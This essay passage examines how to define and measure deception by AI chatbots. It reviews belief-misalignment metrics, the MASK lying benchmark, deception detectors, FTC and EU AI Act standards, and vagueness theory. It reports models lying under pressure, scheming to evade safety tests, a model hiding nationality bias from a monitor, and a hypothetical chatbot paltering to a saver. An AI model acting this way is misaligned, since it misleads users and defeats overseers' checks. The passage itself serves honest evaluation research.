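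Two false beliefs can also cancel out, because the measure concerns the value of the whole result. If the chatbot persuaded Mara that *p* was probably true and also that the fund's fees were much higher than they are, she might value the fund at 88 − 30 = 58. She would then hold two false beliefs without overestimating the fund.

### Letting a language model report the belief

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure how far a conversation moves a listener from the truth in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They had language models hold conversations in four settings. In one, a seller tried to persuade a buyer to view a house with five features, such as its size and whether it had a garage. The other three involved a nutritionist, a charity worker, and two agents bargaining over items.

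If φ is a list of the true features, each written as 1 or 0, and *b* is a list of the listener's beliefs about them, the "belief misalignment" of a conversation is

(‖φ − *b*_after‖ − ‖φ − *b*_before‖) / *n*.

The double bars mean we add up the differences for all the features, ignoring minus signs, and *n* is the number of messages the speaker sends. Mara's example has one feature, whether her savings are guaranteed, and one message, so her score is (0.70 − 0.35) / 1 = 0.35. The score is positive because the remark moved her away from the truth.

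Abdulhai and colleagues chose this measure because counting false or deceptive statements one at a time does not capture their effect on the listener. They also compared it with "deceptive regret", which measures how much the listener's beliefs change in either direction. On that measure, a chatbot that told Mara the truth and lowered her credence from 0.35 to 0 would score as badly as this one.

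They then asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.738 for deceptive regret and between 0.584 and 0.672 for three other measures. With only 60 dialogues, the difference between belief misalignment and deceptive regret could be due to chance. The raters were also judging conversations between language models, so their ratings cannot show whether the measure tracks what a human listener believes.

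The formula uses the beliefs that a language model assigns to the listener based on the conversation so far. This settles every in-between case, but only because the model always outputs an answer. An output of 0.70 for Mara doesn't show whether she has a credence of exactly 0.70 or no precise credence at all.

The paper's mathematical section includes a simpler, "naive" listener, who assumes that anything the speaker tells her about a feature is probably true. If she thinks such statements are right 95 per cent of the time, an outright lie that her savings are guaranteed would raise her credence from 0.35 to about 0.91. But the chatbot told Mara only that no customer had ever lost money. If the naive listener treats this as no information about *p*, her credence stays at 0.35 and the misalignment is zero. The measure therefore detects the palter only if the simulated listener draws the same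 conclusion as Mara.

The formula also adds errors across features, so becoming more accurate about one can offset becoming less accurate about another. Suppose the chatbot then tells Mara the truth about the fund's fees in a second message, which raises her credence in that truth from 0.5 to 0.9. Her total error falls from 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 to 0.70 + 0.1 = 0.80, so the conversation has a negative score even though she is now much more confident in the false claim that her savings are guaranteed. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting each feature separately, as the method allows.

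Dividing by the number of messages has a similar effect. If 70 messages take Mara from 35 to 70, the formula gives 0.35/70 = 0.005, while a single message with the same result scores 0.35. An evaluator comparing conversations of different lengths would have to correct for this before deciding which was more deceptive.

Abdulhai and colleagues also used their measure in training, penalising a model when it moved the simulated buyer away from the truth about the house. The trained model's misalignment was 77.6 per cent lower than that of a comparable model trained to follow instructions. This reduction should carry over to human buyers where the simulation is accurate. A buyer who hears that a house has a garage, and has no reason to doubt it, will almost certainly believe it, so it hardly matters that a language model answers for her. It matters more when the seller calls a small house "quite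 spacious", because human buyers may draw different conclusions.

### The definitions side by side

The table shows what each definition treats as the target's belief and what that implies for Mara. The last column covers a target who is between believing and not believing, or whose confidence doesn't correspond to a single number.

| Definition | What stands for the target's belief | Did the chatbot deceive Mara? | What happens in an unsettled case |
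|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | "False beliefs" in the ordinary sense | Unsettled for Mara alone; yes for the chatbot's general behaviour if enough other savers clearly believe *p* | No verdict on the individual, though the overall pattern may be clear |
| The 2025 survey | A belief that makes the receiver's action rational | Yes if she stays in the fund because she believes *p*; not necessarily if she merely thinks it unlikely to fail | The definition assumes there is a belief, and the evaluator's model of her decisions determines which |
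| Ward and colleagues, as Starace and colleagues restate them | Acting as though *p* were true, and being ready to act differently if it were false | Yes if we test her main savings; no if we test her reserve | A result for each decision, but no rule for choosing between decisions |
| Lang and colleagues | Probabilities that determine how good the result looks | Yes, if we extend the measure to what a system tells people: her overestimate rises from 14 to 28 | A verdict if she has a precise credence; possibly none if she has only a range |
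| Abdulhai and colleagues | A language model's report of what the listener believes | Yes, with a score of 0.35, if the model infers that she now gives *p* 0.70; no if it treats the remark as irrelevant to *p* | Always a number, even if she has no precise credence |

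## Tests of deception that do not ask what the person believes

All the definitions in the table need some account of what Mara believes after the chatbot's remark. An evaluator could instead ignore her beliefs and ask whether the chatbot asserted something it took to be false, whether it withheld or distorted information, or whether its remark would mislead an ordinary saver.

### Asserting what one takes to be false

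A test for lying can ignore the listener, since a lie need not succeed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for language models. It defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, intending the receiver to accept it as true. The benchmark, or standard set of test problems, has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent.

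For most yes-or-no propositions, the procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state a falsehood. For example, it might have to write a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass.
2. They ask it about the proposition three times in a neutral way.
3. They ask two related questions, whose answers should fit the first three if the model has a settled belief.
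4. Another language model reads each reply and records whether it affirms the proposition, denies it or does neither.
5. A program compares the results. If the neutral answers agree with one another and the reply under pressure contradicts them, the model has lied.

A model does not count as lying if it dodges the question under pressure, which is classed as evasion, or if its answers to neutral prompts conflict, which is classed as having "no belief".

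Of ten models compared, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 per cent of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. Across a larger group of 27 models, those trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but, if anything, lied more. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

Some later models score much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 unpublished examples, and its honesty score is the percentage in which a model does not lie. The highest score is about 96%. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 that reasons before answering scored about 95%, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without such reasoning.

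A model can also raise its score by having no settled beliefs, as Scale Labs acknowledges. Suppose two models state the falsehood under pressure in all 100 examples. One gives consistent neutral answers in every example and the other in only 60. The first has lied 100 times and scores 0, while the second has lied 60 times and scores 40.

A commenter on *The MASK Benchmark*, a post about the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, suggested leaving out the evasive and no-belief cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is then honest in 63 per cent of the remaining cases, while most other models score below 50 per cent, so they lie more often than they tell the truth. Another post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, also criticises the original score and recommends reporting the percentage of honest answers.

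The chatbot did not lie to Mara, because its remark was true and nothing suggests that it thought otherwise. Ren and colleagues deliberately test only for explicit falsehoods, not for withholding the truth, so a chatbot that misled people only with true statements could get a perfect score. An evaluator might try to extend the method by asking the chatbot neutrally whether Mara's savings are guaranteed, then comparing its answer with what its remark implied. But the evaluator would first have to decide what the remark implied, which depends on how people would understand it.

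If the chatbot had told Mara that her savings were guaranteed, but consistently denied it when asked neutrally, the test would count this as a lie whatever she came to believe. The definition still mentions the listener's belief, because a liar intends to produce one. But a speaker can definitely intend to convince Mara even if there is no fact about whether he succeeded. Ren and colleagues rely on scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly serve to deceive someone, rather than checking each reply for this intention.

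### When the model's own belief is unsettled

Applying this test requires knowing what the chatbot believes instead of what Mara believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is also hard to determine, and that the question may not always have an answer for current language models.

A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, although convincing evidence could do it. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was.

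Suppose this model tells a user that Qwen's developer made it, but would name Google in a neutral conversation. An evaluator who takes the neutral answer as the model's belief will conclude that the model lied. But if the prompt changed that belief, the model told the user what it takes to be true. Ren and colleagues try to avoid prompts that could change a model's beliefs, but somebody has to judge which prompts could do that.

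Questioning the model further under the same prompt may not help, because a model that is keeping up a lie would presumably lie again. Questioning it under a different prompt may reveal a belief that it did not have when it spoke to the user. Elga and Rayo describe a similar situation with access tables, which list what information a person can use for each purpose. Gemini's table would have a row for each prompt, and the evaluator would have to choose a row.

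Role-play causes a related difficulty. In one of the benchmark's examples, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him everything was secure, and described the agent's posture and steady voice as a novelist might. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, because the breach was stated in the prompt. According to Scale Labs, examples of this type make up 27 per cent of the unpublished set and include no neutral questions, since the prompt already contains the facts.

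Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed any of it. They asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, and three rated most groups of the benchmark's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. An author who writes a lying character is not lying to her readers, and Gemini may have been doing something similar. But the models might not have considered whether the scenes were realistic until they were asked.

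Smith and colleagues are mainly interested in strategic deception, which is narrower than lying. They define it as systematically *attempting* to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. An attempt need not succeed, so this definition also doesn't depend on what the target ends up believing. Unlike a test for lying, it can cover true statements, but the evaluator must find out why the system made them.

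They illustrate the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation looks better. An evaluator could test Mara's chatbot the same way by telling it that she has read her contract and knows nobody will cover her losses. If it makes the remark anyway, it may just have learned that customers who hear the remark tend to stay. If it drops the remark, it was probably trying to affect what she thought. By this test, the chatbot's palter may count as an attempt to deceive, but the evaluator has to establish what the chatbot believed about Mara's beliefs.

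Sometimes a model's written reasoning makes its aim clear. If the chatbot had written, before replying, that the remark would make Mara think her money was guaranteed, few people would doubt what it was trying to do. But Smith and colleagues point out that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that future models may be able to deceive people without writing down a plan.

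### Withholding and distorting information

An evaluator who cannot tell what the chatbot believes can still compare what it told Mara with the information it had. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of "covert actions", in which a model withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Smith and colleagues cite this study as showing that modern training does not eliminate scheming, the use of strategic deception to get around safety tests and controls.

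The evaluator could apply this idea to Mara's case by listing in advance the facts that matter to a decision about the fund and making sure that the chatbot has access to them. He would then check the transcript for facts that the chatbot left out or misstated. If the list includes that nobody has promised to cover losses, the chatbot withheld relevant information. The evaluator can reach this verdict even though the chatbot's statement was true, and without knowing how Mara understood it.

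The test also applies to systems whose motives are unclear. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The researchers set up the training to reward the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its bias, or only acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. An evaluator could submit the same application under two nationalities and compare the summaries. If only one is harsh, the model has distorted relevant information, whichever explanation is right.

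Deciding which facts are relevant is difficult. Every summary leaves things out, and a chatbot that recited the whole contract would be useless. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has faced the same problem with human sellers. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) treats an omission as misleading if the missing information is needed to stop a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people. Other omissions are not deceptive, even if consumers would benefit from the information. By this standard, the chatbot had to mention the lack of a guarantee because its remark suggested that there was one. The evaluator therefore cannot list the relevant facts without considering what listeners are likely to conclude.

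A test that only checks whether a fact appears in the transcript would be too lenient, because the chatbot could mention the lack of a guarantee in the fortieth paragraph of a reply that few people would finish. The FTC has held that a disclaimer in fine print did not correct a misleading advertisement, because hardly anyone would read the fine print.

The test can also be too strict. If Mara were the lawyer who drafted the fund's contract, the chatbot would have withheld the same fact from her without misleading her.

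### What a reasonable consumer would conclude

The FTC's own test puts a standard recipient in the place of the actual one. A claim, an omission or a practice is deceptive if

1. it is likely to mislead consumers,
2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
3. it is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose or do about a product.

Under the policy statement, the issue is whether the practice is likely to mislead, not whether it has misled anyone. The FTC (2016) restated this standard in an enforcement policy statement.

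A seller is not responsible for every misunderstanding. A baker may sell Danish pastry made in America even if a few people think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. If a seller aims a claim at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

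The standard covers true statements that suggest something false. A seller is liable for a misleading secondary message even if the primary message is accurate. For example, the label on Listerine, a mouthwash, put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a list of uses that included colds and the sore throats they cause. The FTC found that this placement implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

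The FTC also looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". In Mara's case, where 70 messages each raised her confidence by half a point, a regulator could therefore ask what impression the whole conversation was likely to leave.

The FTC takes the meaning of an explicit claim from its words. It can often work out an implied claim from the advertisement itself, but otherwise it requires evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement. This may include expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys or copy tests, in which people look at an advertisement and then report what it conveyed to them. In one case, the FTC dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed native Alaskans had made the goods by hand, and it was unwilling to infer this from the goods alone.

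An evaluator could run a copy test by showing the chatbot's remark to 300 savers and showing another 300 the same remark followed by "but nobody has promised to cover losses". He would then ask both groups what, if anything, the message suggested would happen to their money if the fund failed. Suppose 96 people (32 per cent) in the first group and 24 (8 per cent) in the second answer that somebody would repay them. The second group's 8 per cent gives a rough idea of how many would answer this way through carelessness or because they already thought so. Subtracting it from the first group's 32 per cent leaves 24 per cent who seem to have got the idea from the bare remark. The policy statement doesn't specify how large a significant minority must be, so the FTC would still have to decide whether 24 per cent is enough.

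People in a copy test report what a message conveys, not whether they believe it. A saver can answer "It suggests that my money is guaranteed" without believing that it is. The evaluator can therefore use the results even if many of these savers would end up between believing and not believing it, as Mara did. If the FTC accepted the 24 per cent figure and found that the remark was likely to affect where people keep their savings, the remark would be deceptive.

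The standard still involves belief. The policy statement refers to consumers reaching "false beliefs", and a message misleads people only if they tend to accept what it suggests. The FTC usually assumes they do, except for obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. For most advertisements, that is a sensible assumption about consumers in general, but it does not establish what any one of them believes.

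The standard also depends on vague words, such as "likely", "reasonable", "significant" and "material". Two commissioners could agree on every fact about the remark and still disagree about whether it is reasonable for a saver to infer a guarantee from it.

### The European rule on deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act also uses a standard recipient, but adds a requirement of harm. It prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", or subliminal ones, if

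1. the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
2. they therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and
3. this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The EU AI Act does not define "deceptive techniques". The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain that such techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. As a definition of deception, this explanation is circular because it uses the word "deceiving".

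The guidelines are more helpful about evidence. Drawing on European consumer law, they note that even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions. Authorities need only show that a technique is likely to change people's behaviour, not that it has done so. The rule also does not require intent, since an AI system may learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance. But a system that occasionally makes things up may fall outside the rule, particularly if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

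Authorities normally consider the effect on an "average" member of the group the system affects. In consumer law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Courts judge the typical reaction themselves. The European Commission stresses that this is not a statistical test, so nobody has to show that a certain percentage of people were misled, but it advises courts to use behavioural research and other data. A copy test could inform a court's judgement but would not decide it.

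The chatbot's remark could count as a deceptive technique, since it is accurate but misleading. Whether the Act prohibits it depends mainly on harm. If the fund is shaky and savers are likely to lose money they would otherwise have moved, the harm may well be significant. If the fund is sound, the rule probably does not apply, even though the chatbot has misled customers in the same way. Requiring harm makes sense for a prohibition with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the guidelines call for a narrow reading because the fines are so large. But it also means that a finding of no violation does not show that there was no deception.

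The rule also depends indirectly on belief. According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires "understanding and knowledge" of the options and their risks. Knowing that her savings carry a risk requires a saver to believe that they do, so an authority has to consider what an average saver would believe about the fund after hearing the remark.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the three approaches to Mara's case and three variations on it. I use the FTC's standard in the last column because the European rule also requires harm.

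| What the chatbot does | Does it assert what it takes to be false? | Does it withhold or distort relevant information? | Is it likely to mislead reasonable savers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully tells Mara that no customer has ever lost money | No | Yes, if the evaluator's list includes the lack of a guarantee | Yes, if a significant minority would infer a guarantee |
| Tells her that her savings are guaranteed, though it takes this to be false, and she doesn't believe it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
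| Tells her that they are guaranteed because the records it was given are wrong | No | No, because it passes on the information it has | Yes |
| Truthfully mentions the umbrella in the fund's logo, knowing that Mara alone thinks umbrellas mark guaranteed funds | No | Yes, if the list includes the lack of a guarantee | Not for ordinary savers |

In the second row, all three tests return "yes", although the chatbot has deceived nobody. A developer who wants to catch a dishonest chatbot before releasing it, or a regulator who wants to stop a misleading advertisement early, may not mind, because they want to know what the system is liable to do before it deceives anyone. But these tests cannot replace the schema for deciding whether the chatbot deceived a particular person.

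The umbrella is a harder case for a test that uses a standard recipient, because a chatbot can choose its words for one person, while a billboard shows everyone the same ones. The FTC partly addresses this by presuming that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it. This would cover Mara's inference if somebody could show that the company, or perhaps its chatbot, meant her to draw it. The European guidelines allow authorities to examine the effect on a specific individual when manipulation is so personalised that the average person is a poor guide. An authority that did so here would have to find out what umbrellas mean to Mara and how mentioning one affects what she thinks about her savings.

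## What must be fixed for a yes-or-no verdict

An authority that examines the chatbot's effect on Mara, rather than on an average saver, has to decide whether she believes *p*, the false proposition that her savings are guaranteed. "Believes" is vague, and philosophers often study vague words through the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for "heap". One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a collection that isn't a heap into one that is. It seems to follow that a million grains don't make a heap either.

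The same reasoning works for belief:

1. A saver who rates *p* at 100 out of 100, and acts accordingly, believes *p*.
2. If a saver with a given rating believes *p*, so does an otherwise similar saver whose rating is one point lower.
3. Therefore, a saver who rates *p* at 0 believes *p*.

The conclusion is absurd. Most philosophers who work on the puzzle reject the second step, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

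### Sharpenings and their rivals

Supervaluationism starts from sharpenings, the permissible ways of making a vague term exact. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine argues that making a sentence more precise should preserve any truth value it already has. So if one sharpening makes a sentence true and another makes it false, it was neither to begin with.

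On this account, the second step of the argument is false, because on every sharpening there is a cutoff somewhere between 100 and 0. But the cutoff differs between sharpenings. Supervaluationists therefore have to accept that there is a lowest rating at which a saver believes *p*, although this isn't true of any particular rating (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sorites Paradox*, 1997). Similarly, "Mara believes *p* or she doesn't" is true even if neither half is true. Critics find this hard to accept.

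Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp limits that nobody can discover. On this view, Mara might start to believe *p* at an exact point, perhaps a rating of 63 together with a certain pattern of behaviour. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that how people use a word fixes its limits, but nobody knows all the facts about that use or how they determine the limits. Someone who classifies a case very close to a limit may be right, but only by luck.

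On the simple schema, an agent deceives a target by causing her to believe something false. If epistemicists are correct, this schema yields a verdict in every case, but it still isn't crisp, because nobody can state the rule that produces the verdict. Even supporters of epistemicism grant that it is intuitively implausible.

Others hold that truth comes in degrees. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that an adequate account of vagueness must allow some sentences to be truer than false sentences but less true than true ones. "Mara believes *p*" might be true to degree 0.5. This differs from her having a credence of 0.5, since it can be completely true that someone has that credence. On a common rule, a sentence that joins two claims with "and" is only as true as the less true of them. If it is completely true that *p* is false, and true to degree 0.5 that the remark caused Mara to believe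 *p*, then "the chatbot deceived Mara" is true to degree 0.5.

An evaluator who has to answer yes or no would then need to decide what degree of truth is enough for a yes, and justify choosing 0.5 rather than 0.4. We also can't always rank people on a single scale. Suppose another saver, Lena, keeps her emergency reserve in the fund but tells her friends that she isn't sure it is guaranteed. Mara talks more like a believer and Lena acts more like one, so it may be true of neither woman that she believes *p* more fully than the other.

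### Four verdicts on Mara

Mara rated *p* at 70 straight after the chatbot's remark and at 55 a week later. Suppose her rating would have stayed at 35 without the remark. Suppose too that the minimum rating for belief could be 60 or 80, and that we could check for belief straight away or after a week. These choices give four sharpenings of "the chatbot caused Mara to believe *p*".

| Rating that belief requires | Straight after the remark (70) | A week later (55) |
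|---|---|---|
| 60 | Believes *p* | Does not believe *p* |
| 80 | Does not believe *p* | Does not believe *p* |

The chatbot deceived Mara on one sharpening and not on the other three, so for a supervaluationist the claim that it deceived her is neither true nor false. Calling the claim a quarter true, or letting the majority of sharpenings decide, would be a mistake because the proportions depend on which thresholds we allow. If we also allowed a threshold of 65, she would believe *p* on two sharpenings out of six, although nothing about her would have changed.

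### What a developer could promise

Suppose the chatbot's developer wants to promise that the chatbot does not deceive customers. The developer could give a strong guarantee, that nothing the chatbot tells a customer will count as deception on even one permissible sharpening, or a weak guarantee, that nothing it tells a customer will count as deception on every permissible sharpening. The remark to Mara breaks the strong guarantee but not the weak one.

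The strong guarantee forbids much ordinary speech. Suppose a shop's chatbot truthfully tells a customer that a coat is its bestseller, and her credence that the coat is waterproof rises from 0.45 to 0.52. The coat isn't waterproof, and the shop gains if she buys it. If thinking something likelier than not can count as believing it, the chatbot has broken the guarantee. To keep it, the chatbot would have to stop recommending things, or add so many warnings that few customers would read them. An epistemicist might still recommend the strong guarantee as a precaution, because someone who cannot find the line has to stay well away from it to be sure of not crossing it.

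By contrast, a chatbot could raise a thousand savers from 35 to 79 without breaking the weak guarantee, as long as 80 is a permissible threshold. The weak guarantee also gives a developer an incentive to leave customers half convinced, because vague reassurance may sell as well as a clear falsehood, and there is always at least one sharpening on which it isn't deception.

The wording of a weak guarantee matters too. Suppose another saver, Owen, hears the same remark, and his rating rises from 35 to 50 immediately and to 65 after he has thought about it for a week. Suppose also that only two sharpenings are permissible: one requires a rating of at least 60 immediately after the remark, and the other requires it a week later. The chatbot deceived only Mara on the first sharpening and only Owen on the second. Both sharpenings make it true that the chatbot deceived someone, but they disagree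 about whom. The developer could therefore truthfully say that there is no customer its chatbot definitely deceived, even though "our chatbot deceived no customers" would be false.

### Which sharpenings are permissible?

Both guarantees depend on which sharpenings are permissible, and that is also vague, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Thresholds of 60 and 80 seem reasonable and a threshold of 5 does not, but it is unclear whether 51 or 97 is permissible. If 97 is, almost no remark breaks the weak guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* compares higher-order vagueness to twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning.

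If the permissible thresholds run from exactly 55 to exactly 85, there is a sharp line between savers who definitely believe *p* and savers who are in between. This is a serious problem for supervaluationists, who introduced sharpenings to avoid drawing a sharp line through a vague word. Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that supervaluationism fails for this reason, and that fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth, may do better. It is not clear that fuzzy logic does better, because a sharp line between completely true sentences and very slightly less true ones seems just as artificial.

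Some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists, partly because nobody talks about borderline cases of borderline cases. Even if they are right, the developer would still have to find out where the permissible thresholds end. A contract could list them, for example as every whole number from 55 to 85, but the guarantee would then be exact only because somebody had chosen its limits. If somebody has to choose anyway, an evaluator may as well ask what else they must choose to get a definite verdict.

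### Building a test

He must first fix the proposition and establish whether it is true. "My savings are guaranteed" is a poor choice, because some savers may use "guaranteed" to mean only that nobody has lost money so far. A better choice is "If the fund failed, somebody would have a legal duty to repay savers in full", which the contract shows to be false. This wording removes most of the doubt about what savers mean, but it assumes that their state of mind concerns this proposition in particular. A saver who merely thinks "my money is safe there" may have no view about legal duties until she reads the question.

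Next, the evaluator has to fix the elicitation, the procedure that draws out a saver's belief. This means fixing the wording of the question, the form of the answer and any payment for accuracy. This removes the conflict between what a saver says and what she does, because only one kind of evidence then counts. But which kind matters depends on why one asks, as in Schwitzgebel's example of the child who remembers when the Pilgrims landed but not who they were.

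When we use a fixed elicitation, we therefore assume that one setting is enough to credit a person with a belief. Tumulty thinks this is reasonable for some beliefs but not all. If someone seemed to believe in one situation that milk from shops is usually safe to drink, but not in another, we would wonder whether she really believed it in either. A belief that one's savings are guaranteed seems similar, since people expect it to guide both what a saver tells her friends and where she keeps her money.

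Fixing the time of measurement prevents the verdict from changing as a saver's confidence rises and falls. The right time depends on when savers act. If they sign a contract during the conversation, the evaluator should ask them straight away. If they usually take a week to decide, he should wait a week. Either way, he assumes that the beliefs that matter are those that last until then.

The threshold turns every rating into a yes or a no, including those of savers who are in between. Using it assumes that a rating reflects a reasonably definite degree of confidence, and that the same rating indicates a similar state in different people. Two savers may both answer 60 when only one of them has thought carefully about it. A number can also make a concept look more exact than it is. Doctors may count a person as obese if his body mass index is above 30, but the index doesn't measure how much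 of his weight is muscle. Similarly, a rating of 60 doesn't show where a saver keeps her emergency reserve.

To determine what the remark caused, the evaluator needs a comparison message. It might be a neutral message of the same length, such as an explanation of how to change one's address. This fixes what savers would otherwise have heard and lets him ask about *p* only at the end, so that an earlier question doesn't plant the idea. He still has to assume that the question itself doesn't prompt savers who heard the remark to form the belief.

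Finally, the evaluator must specify the population. A remark that misleads first-time savers may have no effect on lawyers who draft investment contracts. If he picks participants at random from the chatbot's actual customers, one person's unusual associations will not decide the result. Sampling this way requires no further assumption about what belief is, but it replaces a question about Mara with one about a group she belongs to.

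### A trial with 1,000 savers

Suppose the evaluator writes down these choices before he starts:

1. The proposition is that somebody would have a legal duty to repay savers in full if the fund failed.
2. Participants rate it from 0 to 100 on an electronic form that accepts only whole numbers.
3. They do so once, a week after reading a message.
4. A participant affirms the proposition if she rates it at 60 or more.
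5. The comparison message explains how to change one's address.
6. The participants are 1,000 of the chatbot's customers, chosen at random, and a computer randomly assigns 500 to each message.

He also needs a rule for turning the result into a verdict. Suppose he will answer yes only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups lies above 5 percentage points. If researchers ran many such trials, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true difference.

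A week later, 110 of the 500 who read the neutral message affirm the falsehood (22 per cent), compared with 205 of the 500 who read the chatbot's remark (41 per cent). The difference is 19 points. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.22 × 0.78/500 + 0.41 × 0.59/500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 13 to 25 points. The verdict is yes.

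Anyone who applies the same rule to the same record must reach the same verdict, as in a cryptographic game. Because the computer assigned the messages at random, the evaluator also has good evidence that the remark caused the difference. He can conclude that the remark substantially increases the proportion of the chatbot's customers who affirm this falsehood a week later. To call that deception, he would still have to establish any further condition the definition requires, such as a benefit to the company.

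The evaluator could find out how much the verdict depends on his choices by running the trial with other sharpenings. He would need new participants for the earlier measurement, since asking people straight away might affect their answers a week later. The results might look like this.

| Threshold and time | Affirm after neutral message | Affirm after chatbot's remark | Difference (95 per cent interval) |
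|---|---|---|---|
| 60, straight away | 23% | 52% | 29 points (23 to 35) |
| 80, straight away | 11% | 24% | 13 points (8 to 18) |
| 60, a week later | 22% | 41% | 19 points (13 to 25) |
| 80, a week later | 10% | 13% | 3 points (−1 to 7) |

The verdict is yes in the first three rows and no in the last. Instead of giving a single verdict, the evaluator could therefore report more informatively that the remark produces many confident believers for a short time, but that few of them remain so confident after a week. The last row is also statistically uncertain, because the trial was too small to show whether the remark has any lasting effect at the stricter standard. If a trial ten times as large found the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 2 to 4 points. The effect would then be almost certainly real, but still too small to count under the evaluator's rule. But no trial,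 however large, would show whether 60 or 80 is the correct threshold for belief.

The trial also does not identify the people the remark affected, because some of the 205 who affirmed the falsehood afterward would have done so anyway, and the record does not show which ones.

Mara would not be among the 205, because she rated *p* at 55 after a week. The evaluator would record her as not affirming *p*, although the remark had raised her rating by 20 points, while a saver whose rating rose only from 58 to 60 would count as affirming it. These results are harmless when comparing two large groups, but they would be strange verdicts on two individuals.

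### Has the evaluator changed the subject?

One objection is that this test measures something other than deception. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, we could settle whether the man was decapitated by stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but we would be answering a different question that only sounds the same. Stipulating that a saver believes whatever she rates at 60 or more seems to change the meaning of "deceive" in the same way.

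The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended this kind of replacement, in which a more exact concept replaces an inexact one for a particular purpose. He called it explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful and, other things being equal, simple. The similarity could be loose, since he allowed considerable differences. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but biologists found it more useful to define fish in a way that excludes them.

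The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto no longer counted as a planet, but the other eight still did. Few people would say that astronomers had stopped talking about planets.

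Carnap's own work includes a closer parallel, involving the word "confirms". When scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they may mean that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, so that *P*(*H* | *E*) is above some threshold, or that the evidence raises its probability, so that *P*(*H* | *E*) is greater than *P*(*H*). Carnap later admitted that he had not always distinguished these two meanings. Confusing them had helped to produce an apparent proof that every statement confirms every other.

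"Deceived" may be ambiguous in a similar way. A definition could require that the remark leave Mara above a threshold for belief, or only that it raise her confidence in a falsehood. With a threshold of 60 and a delay of a week, the remark raised her confidence but did not leave her above the threshold. If evaluators gave these two results different names, they could report both without contradicting each other. Carnap's method allows several explications of one concept, without treating any of them as the correct one.

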